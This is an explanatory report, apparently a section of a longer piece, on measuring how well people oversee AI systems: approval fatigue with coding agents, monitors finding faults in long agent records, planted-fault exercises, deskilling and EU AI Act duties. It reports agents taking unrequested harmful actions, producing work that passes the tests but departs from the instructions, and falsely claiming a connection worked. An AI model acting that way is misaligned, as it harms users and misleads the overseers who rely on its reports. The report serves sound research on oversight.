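The annotators agreed well on the 15 tasks that all three rated (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78). Some of that agreement may come from having read the same criticisms, since a persuasive but wrong criticism could mislead all three. Only one annotator rated each of the other tasks, with periodic checks by a senior colleague.

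Pisupati and colleagues reviewed only tasks in which an AI model had flagged at least one error, because checking the others would have meant looking for errors from scratch. They acknowledge that this favours precision over finding errors the models missed. That is sensible for a dataset about the quality of criticisms, but it is a serious gap if an employer wants to know how well its people and tools work together.

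Suppose an AI flags 300 of 10,000 posts, and 240 of them are harmful. The 9,700 it didn't flag include another 200 harmful posts. A reviewer who judges every flagged post perfectly will have a hit rate of 100% on the posts she sees, but she and the AI together will catch only 55% of the harmful ones. Their employer won't notice the missed posts unless someone also checks unflagged ones. A random sample of 500 unflagged posts would contain about 10 harmful ones. With exactly 10, the employer could estimate that it was catching between 40% and 72% of harmful posts, which is imprecise but enough to show a serious problem.

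Working only on flagged items may also change how strict people are. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* notes that when an AI sorts scans by risk, the higher share of cancers on a radiologist's list may shift her threshold without her realising. In the example, four in five of the flagged posts are harmful, so a reviewer might come to treat a flag as proof of harm. Mixing some unflagged posts into her queue, without marking them, would help prevent this and provide some of the sample the employer needs.

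### Removing the approve button

The design of the buttons might also affect how much people defer to the AI. *Project KALEIDOSCOPE* (Tan, Jaggi and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool from Singapore's government technology agency for testing AI applications such as a human-resources chatbot. An AI judge suggests a label for each of the chatbot's answers and highlights the relevant claims. The reviewer has to choose a label from the full list, rather than approve or reject the suggestion. The designers intended this to reduce automation bias.

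They haven't shown that it does. Their three-week pilot had eight users and about 40 human-reviewed answers, and they didn't compare this interface with any other. Five of the six people who completed a questionnaire said the tool helped them work more efficiently, but that doesn't show whether they caught more of the AI's mistakes. The rule may well have little effect, because the reviewer still sees the suggested label and can copy it with one click.

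The tool also uses the reviewers' labels to decide which AI judges are reliable enough to score answers automatically. If reviewers copy wrong suggestions, a judge that makes the same mistakes will appear to agree with people. Reviewers should therefore label at least some answers before they see any suggestion.

The employer could test the rule by randomly giving half its reviewers an approve button and making the other half choose a label, then showing both groups the same mixture of right and wrong suggestions. If reviewers with the button corrected 40% of the wrong suggestions, each group would need to judge about 390 wrong ones for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 50% among those choosing a label. Ten reviewers in each group could do that with about 40 wrong suggestions each, though larger groups would be safer because individuals differ. A third group that answered before seeing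 the suggestion would show whether hiding it works better than changing the buttons.

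## Assessing people who supervise AI agents

A reviewer who checks an AI's suggested labels still makes each decision herself, whereas an agent keeps acting until someone stops it. The person supervising an agent approves or refuses the steps it proposes, reads the record of what it has done, and decides when to stop it or call in someone with more expertise.

Approving an agent's commands, reviewing the record of its work and deciding when to stop it need different kinds of judgement. An approval takes seconds and concerns one command. A record can run to hundreds of steps, and the fault may lie in two steps that look harmless separately, such as copying customer files into a temporary folder and publishing that folder an hour later. Stopping an agent has risks too, because halting it while it is moving a database may leave half the data in each place.

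### Why approval rates are hard to interpret

Software logs every approval and interruption, so a manager can easily judge supervisors by these counts. Suppose an agent asks to take 1,000 actions, 20 of them harmful. One supervisor reads every request, while another reads none and occasionally refuses one because being interrupted annoys her.

| | Reads every request | Refuses at random |
|---|---|---|
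| Harmful actions refused (out of 20) | 16 | about 0.5 |
| Harmless actions refused (out of 980) | 10 | about 25.5 |
| **Approval rate** | 97.4% | 97.4% |

With a more reliable agent, the right approval rate might be 99.9%, and someone who had stopped reading would come very close to it.

A supervisor may rarely intervene because she has good reason to trust the agent, because she is bored, or because she gives it only tasks it does well. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that interventions by the company's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session with its coding agent, Claude Code, between August and December 2025. The agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same months, so they probably had less to correct. But the count doesn't show whether they noticed the remaining failures.

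### How people supervise coding agents

Claude Code's default settings used to ask the user to approve each action. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an August announcement from Anthropic, reports that users approved 97% of these requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people click without reading, which engineers call approval fatigue. The announcement also explains why Anthropic was replacing most of the requests with an automated check, so the company had an interest in showing that people reviewed them badly.

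The 97% covers only the requests that people still saw. About half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests switched off. While requests are off, there are no decisions to count. If users exempt only the commands they know are safe, the requests they still judge will be riskier on average.

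Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented before starting work. This doesn't prove that they read plans more carefully than commands, because rejecting a plan is often a way of refining the task, and a plan may contain more to disagree with than a command that lists the files in a folder.

In the February study, new users turned on automatic approval for every action in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Anthropic suggests that as people gain experience, they move from checking each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

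That is plausible, but the figures also fit less careful supervision. An agent that doesn't wait for approval may do more in each turn. If a new user's turn contained 5 actions and an experienced user's contained 15, interruptions would have fallen from 1 per 100 actions to 0.6. The experienced users also chose to keep using the product, and they may have differed from the others from the start. Above all, nobody established which actions should have been stopped, so neither the approvals nor the interruptions can be judged right or wrong.

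For the August announcement, Anthropic also ran an experiment with reference answers. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one request displayed a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text was fake, so approving the request did no damage.

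The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%, a figure that chance could shift by about 2 points either way. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. People caught 6 of the 116 it missed, so 110 got past both. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepts that the check is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that it still lets 11% through.

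Anthropic reports that the testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The fall could be due to fatigue or to a difference between people, since those who click through quickly may reach 50 requests more often than those who read each one. A study could separate these explanations by showing the dangerous command at a random point and comparing people who would all have continued that long.

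The experiment scored only whether testers caught dangerous commands, and Anthropic doesn't give the share of harmless commands they refused. If they refused 3%, the same as ordinary users' refusal rate, their d′, which measures how well they could tell dangerous commands from harmless ones, was about 0.8 overall and about 0.2, close to chance, late in a session. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose, and a programmer might read more carefully when a command could delete her own work.

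Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. The agent took a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. An AI model graded the sessions, and the users who approved actions manually may have given the agent different tasks. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the difference came from poor supervision.

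### What a supervisor has to find

Although a dangerous command can be obvious from one line of text, many faults in longer tasks are not, because every step works and the result looks finished. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, October 2026) uses examples from software engineering to set out what someone overseeing such a task has to notice and what evidence they need to notice it.

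| What to notice | Example | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| The instructions left an important choice open | No rule covers unanswered questions in a test of AI models, and the choice of rule can reverse the ranking | The gap in the instructions, and the code that fills it |
| The work departs from the instructions but passes the tests | The program accepts answers with a similar meaning, although the instructions require an exact match | The instruction, and the changed lines of code |
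| The agent made a decision that the user should confirm | A clean-up at the end of a session may delete data that the user wanted to keep | The user's earlier request, and the agent's command |

The researchers built 100 test cases of each kind. For the first kind, they deleted requirements from a task's instructions but left the code that met them. For the second, they made five changes to each program and confirmed that the existing tests still passed but a new test written for each change failed. The third kind came from real conversations in which a user later objected to something the agent had done. They showed the monitor only what came before the objection. These cases are realistic but leave out bad decisions that users never noticed, which may be the hardest to find.

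Sun and colleagues tested eight AI models, rather than people, as monitors. On the real conversations, the models cited at least one of the correct pieces of evidence in 34–55% of cases. When the researchers first organised the record into linked groups of requests, actions and results, this rose to 37–61%. Three of the models did worse on longer records. Without the grouping, their average fell from 67% on the shortest third of records to 42% on the longest third.

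Finding the evidence was partly separate from understanding it. With the organised record, one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, improved its score for locating the changed code from 0.43 to 0.57, but its score for explaining the change stayed at 0.60.

People may do better or worse than these models, and may fail in different ways. Records of real conversations in the set averaged about 54,000 tokens, or roughly 40,000 words. A person reading 250 words a minute would need more than two and a half hours to finish one, so in practice she would skim, search or rely on the agent's own summary. There seems to be no published study of how well human supervisors find such faults in long records.

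### An exercise with planted faults

An employer could test whether supervisors notice faults by planting some in records and simulated sessions. Sun and colleagues applied their method to five research tasks based on real problems, and these tasks suggest what realistic faults look like. In one, an agent reported that a connection to an outside service worked, although it had only reused a stored reply. In another, a new method beat an old one because the agent had let the new one search for longer. A supervisor has to compare the agent's claim with the record to notice either fault.

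The person who plants a fault should check that it has the intended effect and no others, as the researchers did with their changed programs. Sessions without planted faults need checking too, because agents make mistakes of their own.

Suppose two supervisors, Farah and George, each watch 40 short simulated sessions. Half contain one fault, and neither supervisor knows which.

| | Farah | George |
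|---|---|---|
| Faulty sessions stopped (out of 20) | 14 | 14 |
| Stopped before the damage was done | 12 | 6 |
| Correct explanation of the fault | 13 | 10 |
| Clean sessions stopped (out of 20) | 2 | 8 |

Their detection rates are both 70%, but George stops 40% of clean sessions, so he would probably also stop some faulty ones without having noticed the fault. If he notices a share q of the faults and stops 40% of the other faulty sessions anyway, then

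q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.7,

which gives a q of 50%, or 10 faults. The same calculation for Farah gives about 13. Asking for an explanation reveals this directly, and is more useful to whoever has to repair the damage.

Sun and colleagues' labels for the real conversations could serve as a model for marking explanations. Each label states the decision, its effect and what the user needs to confirm, along with the smallest set of evidence that supports it. An employer could give a mark for each part. Two people should mark each explanation independently, without knowing who wrote it.

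Average time to detection is misleading if it leaves out the faults a supervisor missed. Suppose one supervisor catches only 6 faults, each after two steps, so her average is two steps. If a colleague catches the same 6 just as fast and another 8 after ten steps, his average is 6.6, although he did at least as well on every fault. A better measure is the share of all faults caught within, say, two, five and ten steps, counting a fault as missed if the supervisor notices it only after an irreversible action. In simulated sessions, steps are a fairer unit than minutes because some agents work faster than others. For finished records, the employer can measure reading time instead.

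Assessors need to know what share of sessions contain planted faults, because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Half the sessions in Farah's exercise are faulty, probably far more than at work. Her score therefore measures whether she can recognise faults, not how often she will catch them on the job.

To measure whether supervisors are reading the requests, the employer can plant a few false ones in ordinary work, as Anthropic did in its experiment, changing only the displayed text so that nothing dangerous can run. If one in 200 requests were planted, a supervisor who sees 100 requests a day would meet about 10 planted ones a month. If she caught half, the standard error of her catch rate would be 16 percentage points, which is too large to judge her on. Twenty supervisors together would see about 200 planted requests a month, which would reduce the standard error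 to about 3.5 points, small enough to show whether the team was reading the requests.

Reviewing long records is the hardest skill to test. Reading 40 records of the average length in Sun and colleagues' set would take more than 100 hours. Extracts would save time but would probably make the faults easier to find, since the models did better on shorter records. An employer could use extracts to compare people. It could also have each person read two or three full records, then pool those results across the team.

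Anthropic's experiment is the closest published test of human supervisors, but it covers only the approval of single commands. Nobody appears to have published an exercise that scores people on detection, speed, false stops and explanations together. An employer that runs one would have no outside results to compare its scores with, and should check whether those scores predict which faults people catch in real work.

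### Whether supervisors lose their skill

A supervisor who can recognise a fault today may lose that ability if software does most of the checking. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025). In late 2021 the centres began using an AI system that highlights growths, and from then on the system was on or off depending on the date.

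| | Colonoscopies | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, with the AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with the AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Unassisted detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for patients' age and sex made almost no difference. Comparing only the last two rows would suggest that AI helped, although detection with AI was no higher than it had been before the system was introduced.

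But the study wasn't randomised, and other things changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, argues that the heavier workload could have lowered detection by leaving doctors tired or short of time. He also doubts that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose real skill in three months, and suggests they may only have changed their habits.

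The results also varied a lot between doctors. About two thirds of the fall came from the five women, whose detection rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%. The 14 men's rate went from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that rates at the centres that started highest may have fallen partly because they had been unusually high. Doctors found the same number of advanced adenomas, the kind that matter most, per colonoscopy as before.

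*Augmentation or erosion?*, the review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of such a loss of skill. A more recent trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no clear loss. In the trial, 13 Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They found at least one growth of 5 mm or more in 29.7% of patients before the AI was introduced and 30.0% after it was removed.

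The two studies don't necessarily conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so any loss may have been temporary. The six experienced Norwegians also detected no more with AI than without it, and people who gain nothing from a tool may not come to depend on it. The trial doesn't rule out a sizeable loss either, because at the unfavourable end of the confidence interval for those six, their detection rate would have fallen from 28.3% to about 23%.

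This evidence is too weak to predict how much skill, if any, a supervisor of AI agents will lose. But it does justify measuring people's unassisted work, because an employer whose staff always use the tool can't see a decline until the tool fails. To work unassisted, a supervisor could read some records without an automated monitor's warnings, or do some of the agent's tasks herself so that she remembers where those tasks go wrong.

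Occasional unassisted work may not preserve skill. The Polish doctors did nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI after they started using it, and their unassisted detection still fell. If AI caused the decline, working without AI that often didn't prevent it. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which people would work with and without AI in a random order.

An employer should start measuring before it introduces a monitor, so that it has a baseline. It would need about 290 planted faults before and 290 after to have an 80% chance of noticing a fall from 80% to 70% in the share of faults supervisors catch unaided. Thirty supervisors would be enough if each were tested on about ten faults per round. Some supervisors should keep working without the monitor, because new agents, new tasks or a heavier workload could also change the results.

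### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. An agent that tidies a company's code would not normally count as high-risk.

Article 14 is mainly about design. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, has to build it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people responsible must be able to

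- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

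Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the support they need. Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious enough risk, and normally keep the logs they control for at least six months. Those logs could provide realistic material for exercises, if data protection law allows it.

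These duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, including recruitment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed them, as The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

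Organisations have a duty to appoint competent people, but the two articles don't set a minimum detection rate, require planted faults or say how often to reassess anyone. EU rules go further at many airports, where screeners have to meet a minimum detection rate. An organisation might offer course certificates and job descriptions as evidence that it meets Article 26, but these don't measure whether its supervisors would notice an agent's mistake. Results from a planted-fault exercise would be better evidence, and would also show which people need more training, more time or a different job.
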